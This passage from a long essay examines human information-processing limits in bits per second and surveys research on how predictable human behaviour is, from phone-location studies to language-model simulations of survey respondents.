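A limit on genius could still be too high to rule out anything people actually attempt, and the limit that physics sets certainly is. Hans Bremermann argued in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that a gram of matter can process information only up to a maximum rate. By his estimate, a computer as large as the earth could not have processed more than about $10^{93}$ bits in the whole age of the earth. Ashby took up the idea in a 1965 journal entry, summarised in ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit*, and declared it physically impossible to select one item from a set whose size is a number with more than about $10^{47}$ digits. Bremermann's rate is roughly $10^{47}$ bits per gram per second, so a brain of 1.4 kilograms could in principle process about $10^{50}$ bits a second, far more than anyone supposes Archimedes's brain did.

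Bremermann's limit rules out some methods. Bremermann noted that the tree of possibilities in theorem proving and problem solving grows exponentially, and he expected that faster computers alone would not get around the difficulty. But a problem too large to solve by trying every possibility may still be solvable, because the solver may know a rule or be able to work on one part at a time. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2019) likewise rejects the idea that gaining knowledge must involve computation on an astronomical scale. According to its abstract, though, the reasoning ultimately rests on an ethical standpoint, so it is weak evidence about what brains can compute.

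The number of bits a task requires also depends on how we count the alternatives, and an estimate in Ashby's 1956 paper is far too high because of how he counted them. He imagined a chess position with ten men on each side, each able to move to about six squares, and asked how many possibilities there are in the next two moves by White and the next two by Black. He counted $6^{10}$ at each step and about $6^{40}$ altogether, which would take a machine examining a million a second nearly a billion billion years. Ashby warned that this was a crude upper bound, but it is cruder than he suggested, because a chess player moves only one man at a time. That leaves about 60 moves at each step and 13 million sequences in all, which the same machine could examine in 13 seconds. Picking out the best sequence then takes 24 bits of selection instead of 103.

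The limit is informative only if it is the much lower one that human senses, memory and hands impose, and only if someone measures it. Even then, it matters most when the information is new, has no pattern and arrives fast. Nobody can write down random digits at a hundred a second, however gifted they are. The limit matters much less for the slow work that usually earns people the name of genius. At Ashby's figure of 10 bits a word, a novel of 100,000 words contains a million bits. An author who finishes it in a year by writing for two hours a day produces about 0.4 bits a second, one fiftieth of the rate at which Ashby's speaker talks.

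Ashby was right that a genius has a limit, but the limit doesn't explain much about genius. Dickens's neighbours could presumably read and talk roughly as fast as he could, and they did not write *Bleak House*. He differed from them in how well he selected, and he was working far below any limit on how much he could take in or put out. Ashby's argument gives us no reason to think that the best work so far is close to the best that people can do.

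### One person or a team

Ashby qualified his claim in the 1958 paper by noting that "human capacity" could refer to one person, a team or a whole society. A limit on each person doesn't set the same limit on a team of $n$ people, whose capacity may be up to $n$ times as high if the team is well organised.

Ashby illustrated the condition about organisation with the matches that large chess clubs used to play against the world champion. A club usually chose its moves by majority vote, which made its play planless and mediocre, or followed its best player, which left everyone else with almost nothing to do. Either way, the club played with the capacity of about one brain.

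Whether a team can get close to $n$ times the capacity of one person depends on how well the task divides. Ten guards who each watch a different door can cover ten times as many doors as one guard, but ten people who all read the same page take in only one page. When members' decisions depend on what others have found out, they also have to communicate, which uses some of the capacity they need for the task. Ashby's figure of $n$ is best read as a maximum. It still weakens the case against looking to human intelligence for help with large social problems, because that case was about individuals like Napoleon and Archimedes, not groups like governments and laboratories.

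### Bounded but not yet predictable

Ashby's argument puts a limit on how reliably a person can select right answers. It does not address how surprising those answers are or show that anyone can predict what a person will do.

Ashby's account of genius suggests a reason to expect some unpredictability. Candidate ideas can come from any random source, and the skill lies in testing them. If only one candidate can pass the test, an observer who already knows the right answer can predict what a good selector will choose. But many tasks have more than one acceptable answer. If a test accepts one in a million of the $2^{73}$ strings in Ashby's example, about $2^{53}$ still pass. Chance may decide which of them turns up first, so an observer could know exactly how such a mind tests its ideas and still be unable to predict which idea it will have next.

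## How much information can a person take in, hold and act on?

Psychologists began measuring human limits in bits in the early 1950s, a few years after Shannon published his theory of information. Researchers have since measured how fast people process information when pressing keys, pointing, typing, reading, memorising cards and playing video games, and most of the rates are between about 5 and 20 bits a second. People can also keep only about four separate items in mind at once, although an item can be anything from a digit to a familiar phrase.

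### Choosing and judging

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick had people respond to lamps that lit up in random order, with a different movement for each lamp. Their response time grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and expressed the choices in bits. Each extra bit added about a fifth of a second, so going from two lamps to four slowed people as much as going from four to eight. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 review by the California Institute of Technology neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, gives this as a rate of about 5 bits a second. Hyman also made some lamps light up more often than others. People then responded faster on average, as expected if response time depends on entropy and not just on the number of lamps.

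Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. He measured the difficulty of hitting a target as $\log_2(2A/W)$, where $A$ is the distance to the target and $W$ is its width. Moving a pen 16 centimetres to a strip 1 centimetre wide is therefore a 5-bit movement, and someone who does it in half a second transmits 10 bits a second. Fitts's practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits a second. People using an ordinary computer mouse averaged 4.8 to 6.4 in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

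Another limit applies to absolute judgement, which means identifying one thing with nothing to compare it to. George Miller collected the evidence in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Listeners can label two or three tones of different pitch almost perfectly, but they start to confuse them when there are about five. However many tones there are, listeners convey no more than about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying six tones without a mistake. The limit was slightly lower for loudness and saltiness, and a little over 3 bits for the position of a pointer on a line. People can still recognise hundreds of faces, because faces differ in many ways at once. When sounds differed in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners conveyed about 7 bits.

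### Holding information in memory

Miller's seven is better known as a limit on short-term memory, and *Artificial Stupidity* credits him with showing that people can hold about seven concepts in mind. Miller found that this limit isn't a fixed number of bits. A typical person can repeat back about nine binary digits (9 bits) or about five words from a list of a thousand (about 50 bits). He therefore measured the limit in units such as digits or words, which he called *chunks*. Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that people can hold only about four chunks when experimenters keep them from rehearsing or grouping the material.

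The information in four chunks depends on how many different chunks the person knows. Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, supposes that an adult can distinguish 10,000 categories of object. Four objects then have $10^{16}$ possible combinations, or about 53 bits, compared with 4 bits for four binary digits.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much information people hold in long-term memory. He compared how well people did on memory tests with how well they would have done without studying the material, and converted the improvement into bits. For several kinds of material, people gained roughly 2 bits per second of study. He estimated that a person accumulates around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime, after allowing for forgetting.

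Counting the connections between brain cells gives a far larger figure. Zheng and Meister multiply $10^{14}$ synapses by about 5 bits each and get $5\times10^{14}$ bits, or roughly 60 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate of what the brain needs to store, because it assumes that every combination of connection strengths would make a working brain. Landauer's figure is 500,000 times smaller because he counted only what people could show they remembered.

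It is easy to misuse these storage figures by comparing a number of bits with a number of possibilities. Nikolić makes this mistake when he applies Ashby's law to a similar count of $4.6\times10^{14}$ bits. He calculates that English has about $2\times10^{18}$ five-word sentences of one simple pattern, and concludes that a brain with so few bits could not tell most of them apart without a further level of adaptation. But 61 bits are enough to give each of those sentences its own label.

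### Where the figure of 10 bits a second comes from

Zheng and Meister use a fast typist, copying from a manuscript, to explain how they measure human throughput. The typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, and a word has about 5 characters. Shannon had estimated how much information each character carries by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. They were right so often that he put English at roughly 1 bit per character. The typist's rate is then

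$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits, and a typist at 120 words a minute would produce almost 48 bits a second. But typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, so their speed evidently depends on the regularity of English. Shannon's range for English was about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which puts the typist between 6 and 13 bits a second. Ashby assumed 10 bits a word, twice the 5 used here, so his speaker reached 20 bits a second at the same 120 words a minute. Most people type much more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

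At 10 bits a second, an 80-year life comes to

$$10\times 80\times 3.15\times10^{7}\approx 2.5\times10^{10}\ \text{bits},$$

or roughly 3 gigabytes. This assumes that the person never sleeps and never forgets. Sixteen waking hours a day bring it down to about 2 gigabytes, and Landauer's estimate is only 4 per cent of the full total.

The senses can take in far more information than the typist produces. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million in one eye about 1.6 billion. That is about 100 million times the typist's rate, a ratio they call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second.

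They give similar calculations for many other activities:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | letters taken in per glance | 28–45 |
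| Speaking, in 17 languages | syllables per second | 39 |
| Naming objects in a brief display | two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The higher figures are less certain than the others. The estimate for speech doesn't correct for much of the redundancy in language. If we count as we did for the typist, someone narrating at 160 words a minute produces only 13 bits a second. The estimate for reading seems too high, because Zheng and Meister also write that speed readers triple their rate to reach 700 words a minute. That puts an ordinary reader at about 233 words a minute, or 19 bits a second. In the object experiment, viewers presumably kept working out what they had seen after the picture disappeared, so dividing by half a second overstates their rate.

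Zheng and Meister's figure for the video game Tetris, about 7 bits a second, looks too low. A piece has up to 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits a second at most. Zheng and Meister claim only that their estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, which is enough to establish the gap between the senses and behaviour. But "10 to 20 bits a second at best" is a safer summary of the limit than "10".

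### Does the figure leave out most of what people do?

The typist's muscles do far more than select keys, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so neither adds bits. Without a task, the count would have no natural limit. Measuring the movement of a scratched toe in microns instead of centimetres distinguishes more positions, which raises the entropy.

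The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the low figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025). Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* as an example of resistance to such a low figure.

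Zheng and Meister partly allow for this objection by distinguishing an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals in parallel, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions at a few bits a second. But the objection still matters for Ashby's argument, because keeping one's balance on a moving bus is regulation in his sense, with each lurch needing its own correction. The whole body's capacity to regulate must therefore be higher than 10 bits a second, though nobody seems to have measured it. The low figure applies to deliberate selection, which is closer to what Ashby meant by intelligence.

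Another objection is that people may learn a great deal from what they see without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at only about 40 of the possible 180 degrees of orientation, and even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. The calculation works well for one fact about the visual world, but it doesn't measure how many such facts a brain picks up over a lifetime, and the same sum would be hard to do for learning to recognise a friend's walk.

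In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister responds to the suggestion that finger speed sets the limit by saying that people take in information at about the same rate even when they don't have to move. The blindfolded cube solver in the table spent 5.5 seconds looking and about 7 seconds turning, so looking wasn't much faster. The solver had to memorise the cube as well as see it, but card memorisers who must wait five minutes before recalling the pack take in information at least as fast. An ordinary keyboard does seem to hold typists back, though only by a factor of two. Court reporters press several keys at once on a special keyboard, and the usual American qualification requires them to record testimony at 225 words a minute, which is about 19 bits a second by the same calculation as for the typist.

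Bits may not be the right measure at all. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, Shannon was uneasy about the spread of his theory into other fields. His theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while someone who studies thinking usually wants to know about one particular message. A typist who copies a shopping list may have the same throughput as one who copies a proof, because throughput measures how much people select per second, not how much thought each selection takes.

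### Do exceptional performers exceed the limits?

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even then, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The master therefore did better because he remembered familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and not because he had a better memory for chess pieces in general. The beginner had to remember single pieces. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups.

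Practice can increase memory for digits even further. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported training an undergraduate for about 230 hours. Hearing one digit a second, he could recall seven at the start and 79 by the end. He was a keen runner and had learned to code groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became "3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile". His memory span for letters of the alphabet was still about six.

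His feat was remarkable for its length rather than its speed. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so at one digit a second he took in 3.3 bits a second. Recoding can pack more bits into each chunk, but it cannot shorten material that has no pattern, so he still had to take in every digit. Memory champions also use codes, typically turning cards or digits into vivid images and placing them along a familiar route. Even the card memoriser in the table took in less than 18 bits a second. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight, seems to need fewer bits a second still. Zheng and Meister suppose that he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight. That would be 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits a second.

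Only one clear report, from 1970, describes a much higher rate. A woman could apparently combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots that she had seen on different days. She had viewed each for two minutes, which implies that she took in nearly 100 bits a second. Nobody has published a supporting result since, so the report is weak evidence against the limit.

A person can do mental arithmetic very quickly without exceeding the limits on information throughput. The *Guinness Book of Records* credits Shakuntala Devi with multiplying two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980. If the time is right, she took in 86 bits at about 3 bits a second, which is well within those limits. The usual written method would need 169 single-digit multiplications, or six a second, as well as the additions. But every intermediate result follows from the two numbers, so none of them counts as new information.

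Exceptional performers have had memory spans at least ten times the ordinary one in their own fields, but no one has reliably taken in new information at more than about twice the usual rate. These performers differ from other people mostly in the codes and procedures they have learned.

### What a chooser with limited capacity does

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to consider every option and choose the best, as economists often assumed they did. This idea is now called *bounded rationality*. Instead, people *satisfice*, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it.

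Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle, and offers arrive one at a time, anywhere between £0 and £100 with equal probability. If she accepts the first offer of at least £80, she will on average see five offers and sell for £90. She would need to collect nine offers and take the highest to get the same average price. She also doesn't have to remember earlier offers or compare offers with one another. An observer who knows her minimum can predict that she will sell for between £80 and £100, but would need to know the order of the offers to predict the exact price.

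Simon's account leaves open where the standard comes from. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper of that name, researchers work out which strategy gives the best results after accounting for the time and thought it requires, then check whether people use it. If waiting for each offer costs the seller £2 and she can wait as long as she likes, the best standard is £80. If each offer costs her £8, the best standard falls to £60. The theory therefore predicts how people's choices should change when thinking takes more effort or waiting costs more.

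Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found people economising in this way. Eleven subjects used a joystick to follow a target on a screen, and the target's path was more predictable in some conditions than in others. Lam and Zénon separated the movements subjects could make by prediction from the corrections they made after seeing the target move unexpectedly. The corrections took about 1 bit a second for the most predictable paths and up to 12 for the least predictable. This seems to contradict Hick's constant rate, but it makes sense if people make an effort only where it improves their performance. In that case, 10 bits a second is better understood as a ceiling than as a normal speed.

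People make mistakes when a task demands more than their capacity. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied the uncertainty of what people saw and how long they saw it. From how accuracy depended on the information rate, they estimated that people can select and prioritise only 3 to 4 bits of information a second.

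Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* tells us how large the mistakes must be. If a quantity varies along a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and someone can keep only $R$ bits about it, the average squared error $D$ is at least

$$D=\sigma^2\,2^{-2R}.$$

Suppose a witness has to remember the heights of strangers, which vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With 1 bit per stranger, the typical error is at least 5 centimetres, and with 2 bits it is at least 2.5. If the witness has 4 bits in all, remembering four strangers instead of two doubles the error. The best use of the limited bits pulls each memory toward the mean. With 1 bit, the witness should remember a man 20 centimetres above the mean as 15 centimetres above it, on average.

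In experiments, people's memories become less precise as the number of items grows, and their estimates drift toward the middle of the range. Chris Sims's *Rate-Distortion Theory and Human Perception* (2016) uses the theory to explain such results. The explanation is more convincing when a capacity measured in one task predicts the errors in another than when researchers choose the capacity, and the weight given to each kind of error, to fit the data they want to explain.

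### Machines on the same measures

Language models are the easiest machines to compare with people on these measures, since they also take in and produce text. They process it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, accepts up to a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. A person reading at 233 words a minute would need about 54 hours to read that much. Many commercial models produce around 100 tokens a second. At 1 bit per character, that is 400 bits a second, equal to the output of forty fast typists.

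Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They studied much smaller models, but if the estimate holds for Kimi K2, that model can store about 450 gigabytes.

A model's million tokens are more like pages open on a desk than the four chunks a person holds in working memory, and models often miss or misuse details in very long inputs. The two figures therefore don't show that the machine's working memory is hundreds of thousands of times larger. The storage comparison depends on which human figure we choose. Kimi K2 has 3,600 times the capacity that Landauer found people using, but less than a hundredth of what Zheng and Meister's count of synapses would allow.

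Output rates also mislead because speed is useless unless the output is right for the task, as with a random generator of letters. Greater speed helps only with tasks for which someone has found a method that works, so Zheng and Meister are not justified in expecting machines to excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling. Speed alone can still decide a contest, so organisers of matches between people and programs in the video game StarCraft have limited how many actions the programs may take.

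People and language models differ most in how much information they receive while learning. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly $6\times10^{13}$ bits at 1 bit per character. That is more than 2,000 times what a person could take in over 80 years at 10 bits a second. Yet people learn to speak, reason and find their way around a town within a few years. Either they learn far more from each bit, perhaps because evolution has already supplied much of what they need, or the 10-bit figure leaves out a large part of what they learn through their senses.

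## How well can human behaviour be predicted?

Researchers have tried to forecast where phone users will be in the next hour, which button people will press in an experiment, how they will answer a survey and whether their family will face eviction. Most of these forecasts beat a simple baseline, which is all that step 9 of the argument requires, but by margins that range from wide to very small. Accuracy is highest for daily routines and lowest for events in people's lives years later.

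### Where someone will be in the next hour

In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues at Northeastern University estimated how predictable people's movements are. They used three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile-phone users, chosen from about 10 million. The records showed the nearest tower each time a phone was used. Song and colleagues converted each person's records into an hourly sequence of towers and corrected statistically for the hours when the phone was idle.

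If a typical user had picked at random among the places in their record, each hour would have brought about 6 bits of uncertainty. The order and timing of actual visits reduced this to about 0.8 bits. To turn that figure into a limit on accuracy, Song and colleagues used *Fano's inequality*, which, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains, gives an upper bound on predictability for each level of entropy. Suppose a person moves among $N$ places, and $S$ bits of uncertainty about the next place remain for someone who knows the person's history. The share of correct forecasts then cannot exceed the value of $\Pi$ that solves

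$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H(\Pi)$ is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities $\Pi$ and $1-\Pi$, here a right and a wrong forecast. The second term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the forecast is wrong, and it assumes the worst case, in which all the other places are equally likely.

With 50 possible places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, the ceiling on forecast accuracy can be found by trying different values. If forecasts are right 93 per cent of the time, uncertainty about whether a forecast is right contributes 0.37 bits. The other 7 per cent of cases each leave 49 possible places, or $\log_2 49 \approx 5.6$ bits of uncertainty, which adds 0.39 bits on average. The total is 0.76 bits at 93 per cent accuracy and 0.85 bits at 92 per cent. It equals 0.8 bits at about 92.6 per cent, which is the ceiling.

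Most users in the study had a predictability ceiling close to 93 per cent, and none had a ceiling below 80 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten kilometres.

Even a perfect forecaster might not reach the ceiling. Suppose that in four hours out of five a man is equally likely to be in either of two places, and in the fifth his location is certain. His average uncertainty is also 0.8 bits, but nobody could forecast his location correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues did not build a forecaster, but they found that guessing a person's most frequent location for a given hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time, rising to 90 per cent at night. So even if 93 per cent is attainable, a better method could improve on this rule by at most about 23 percentage points.

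In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues forecast the movements of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. They estimated a ceiling on accuracy of 88 per cent, but models that predicted the next place from recent ones were right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the type of trajectory. No model can beat a true ceiling, so either the 95 per cent comes from people more regular than the average, or the estimated ceiling is too low. The second explanation is plausible because, according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), the usual method overestimates entropy when records are short, which lowers the estimated ceiling. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) raises the more basic objection that Fano's inequality is meant for sources with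 a known probability distribution, and nobody knows in advance the distribution behind a person's movements.

### What the 93 per cent leaves out

The study measured only location, which is a tiny part of behaviour, but the university announced the result under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). At 0.8 bits an hour, a day of someone's whereabouts contains about 19 bits. The fast typist in Zheng and Meister's calculation produces that much in two seconds.

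The location data were also coarse, because a tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. Someone who walked from the office to a nearby restaurant often counted as staying put. Short time steps raise the predictability figure too. If a woman changes place four times a day, a forecaster who always answers "the same place as last time" will be right for 20 out of 24 hourly steps, or 83 per cent. With ten-minute steps, the same forecaster is right 140 times out of 144, or 97 per cent, but still never anticipates a move.

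*Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) calculated the ceiling for three datasets and got very different results. One dataset came from Gowalla, an app whose users checked in at places they visited. Check-ins leave out the hours people spend asleep or at their desks, and the Gowalla users' ceilings clustered around 40 per cent. Twenty-three users never checked in at the same place twice.

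Such users are extreme cases of a general problem. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which used precise location data for more than 400 people, identifies visits to new places as a key limit on accuracy. A forecaster that picks only from the places in someone's record cannot predict a visit to a new one.

### People who try to be unpredictable

Predicting people who are trying to be random is a harder test than predicting commuters, who have no reason to hide where they are going, but people are surprisingly bad at being random. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) describes a basic consensus that human sequences contain systematic patterns. The best-known pattern is the *alternation bias*, which *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* discusses.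 When people make up a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails more often than a real coin does. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 people each produce two sequences of 300 numbers and looked for recurring patterns and variations on them.

Claude Shannon built a machine in 1953 to exploit such habits. It played matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails; one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. The machine distinguished eight situations by whether the player won or lost the round before last, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stored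 whether the player went on to repeat or change their choice on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again; otherwise it guessed at random. For example, suppose a player loses, changes to tails and wins. If she kept her choice after the last two times she lost, changed and won, the machine predicts tails again.

This takes only two bits of memory for each situation, or sixteen altogether. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) links to an online version and calls it very difficult to beat. However, Breazu and colleagues measured the machine's performance only against other machines. They also tried their own newer predictor on some people. It usually won, but they did not consider those results statistically meaningful.

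Behaviour that is predictable in this sense can still be very uncertain. If someone switches 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, an opponent who always bets on a switch will win 60 per cent of the rounds, which is enough to make money. Each choice still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the patterns and whether people could learn to avoid them. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, argue that the mind draws each item from near the previous one, by the same method it uses to estimate probabilities. They found the same deviations when people generated items from distributions they had only recently learned, which counts against the idea that the flaws come from suppressing old habits. *Voluntary Generation of Hyperchaotic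 Visuo-Motor Patterns* criticises earlier studies for limiting people to an unnaturally small number of options, typically eight, and reports an experiment in which participants were asked to make unpredictable movements in two dimensions instead. People can also make their choices unpredictable by tossing a coin, in which case Shannon's machine does no better than chance.

### Choices in psychology experiments

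The broadest attempt to forecast individual choices is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to learn which pays better.

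Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The model received the instructions and everything a participant had done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. Its score was the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, Llama 56 per cent, and the specialised models 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

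It also did fairly well on experiments it had not seen. The training data included a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. When the same task came with a story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model 0.61. Its advantage was larger in a game with three slot machines, where a model designed for two handled the change badly. Binz and colleagues had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data, and there Centaur scored 1.65 to Llama's 1.92, or typical probabilities of 19 and 15 per cent. (These can't be compared directly with the 64 per cent, because the tasks offer different numbers of possible answers.)

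People's choices can also follow a rule much simpler than the model that predicts them. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of different reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible strategy behind the choices, in which people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 182 and Centaur scored 73. The researchers then looked at choices that only Centaur had predicted and found people siding with a more reliable expert even when there was no tie. A weighted average of the two considerations scored 72, about the same as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

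Critics have mainly attacked the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could equally be fitted to data that have nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone may not distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Both objections seem right, but they don't affect step 9, which requires accurate forecasts, not an explanation.

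The limits that Binz and colleagues acknowledge matter more for step 9. Their experiments mostly concern learning and decision-making, and exclude anything that can't be put into words. The participants come largely from rich Western countries. Centaur is given no information about who a participant is, so it can distinguish between participants only by their earlier choices in the same experiment.

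### Simulated people and digital twins

Other researchers have tried to simulate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI system interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers gave a language model the information about one person and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

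The main test consisted of 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The model was not given the person's answer to the question it had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
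| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Knowing a person's age, sex, race and politics therefore barely improved the model's predictions over giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and surveys together, the model covered two thirds of the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency. Such results are commonly reported as accuracy divided by consistency, which is 92 per cent here, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same measure.

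The model was much worse at predicting what people did in economic games, such as how much of a sum of money they would share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the sample mean for everyone (0.28). The interviews didn't improve these predictions, and the simulated people stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. In the five experiments, the best-informed simulations ranked the effects well but exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9.

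In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulations of this kind more widely. They use *digital twin* to mean a language model given detailed information about a real person, in this case the person's answers to more than 500 questions. Such twins had looked promising in earlier work. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7 per cent, which is 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and compared each person's responses with their twin's.

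They scored accuracy by distance, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 0.833. The twins, which had hundreds of answers about each person's personality, abilities and preferences, averaged 0.748. That was only 0.002 more than the same model scored with just 14 demographic facts about each person. With no information about the person, the model scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

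The twins did slightly better at telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people.

The choice of questions probably explains much of why Park and colleagues got much better results. Both their interviews and the General Social Survey cover politics, religion, family and work. By their own estimate, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten during the interviews and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about situations that the original 500 questions had not covered. Park and colleagues' model also failed when it had to predict what people did with money from what they said about themselves, which suggests that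 a better language model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that researchers can't tell from accuracy alone how many real participants digital twins could replace. Twins that are right about everything except the difference between two groups may be useless to someone who wants to measure that difference.

### How lives turn out

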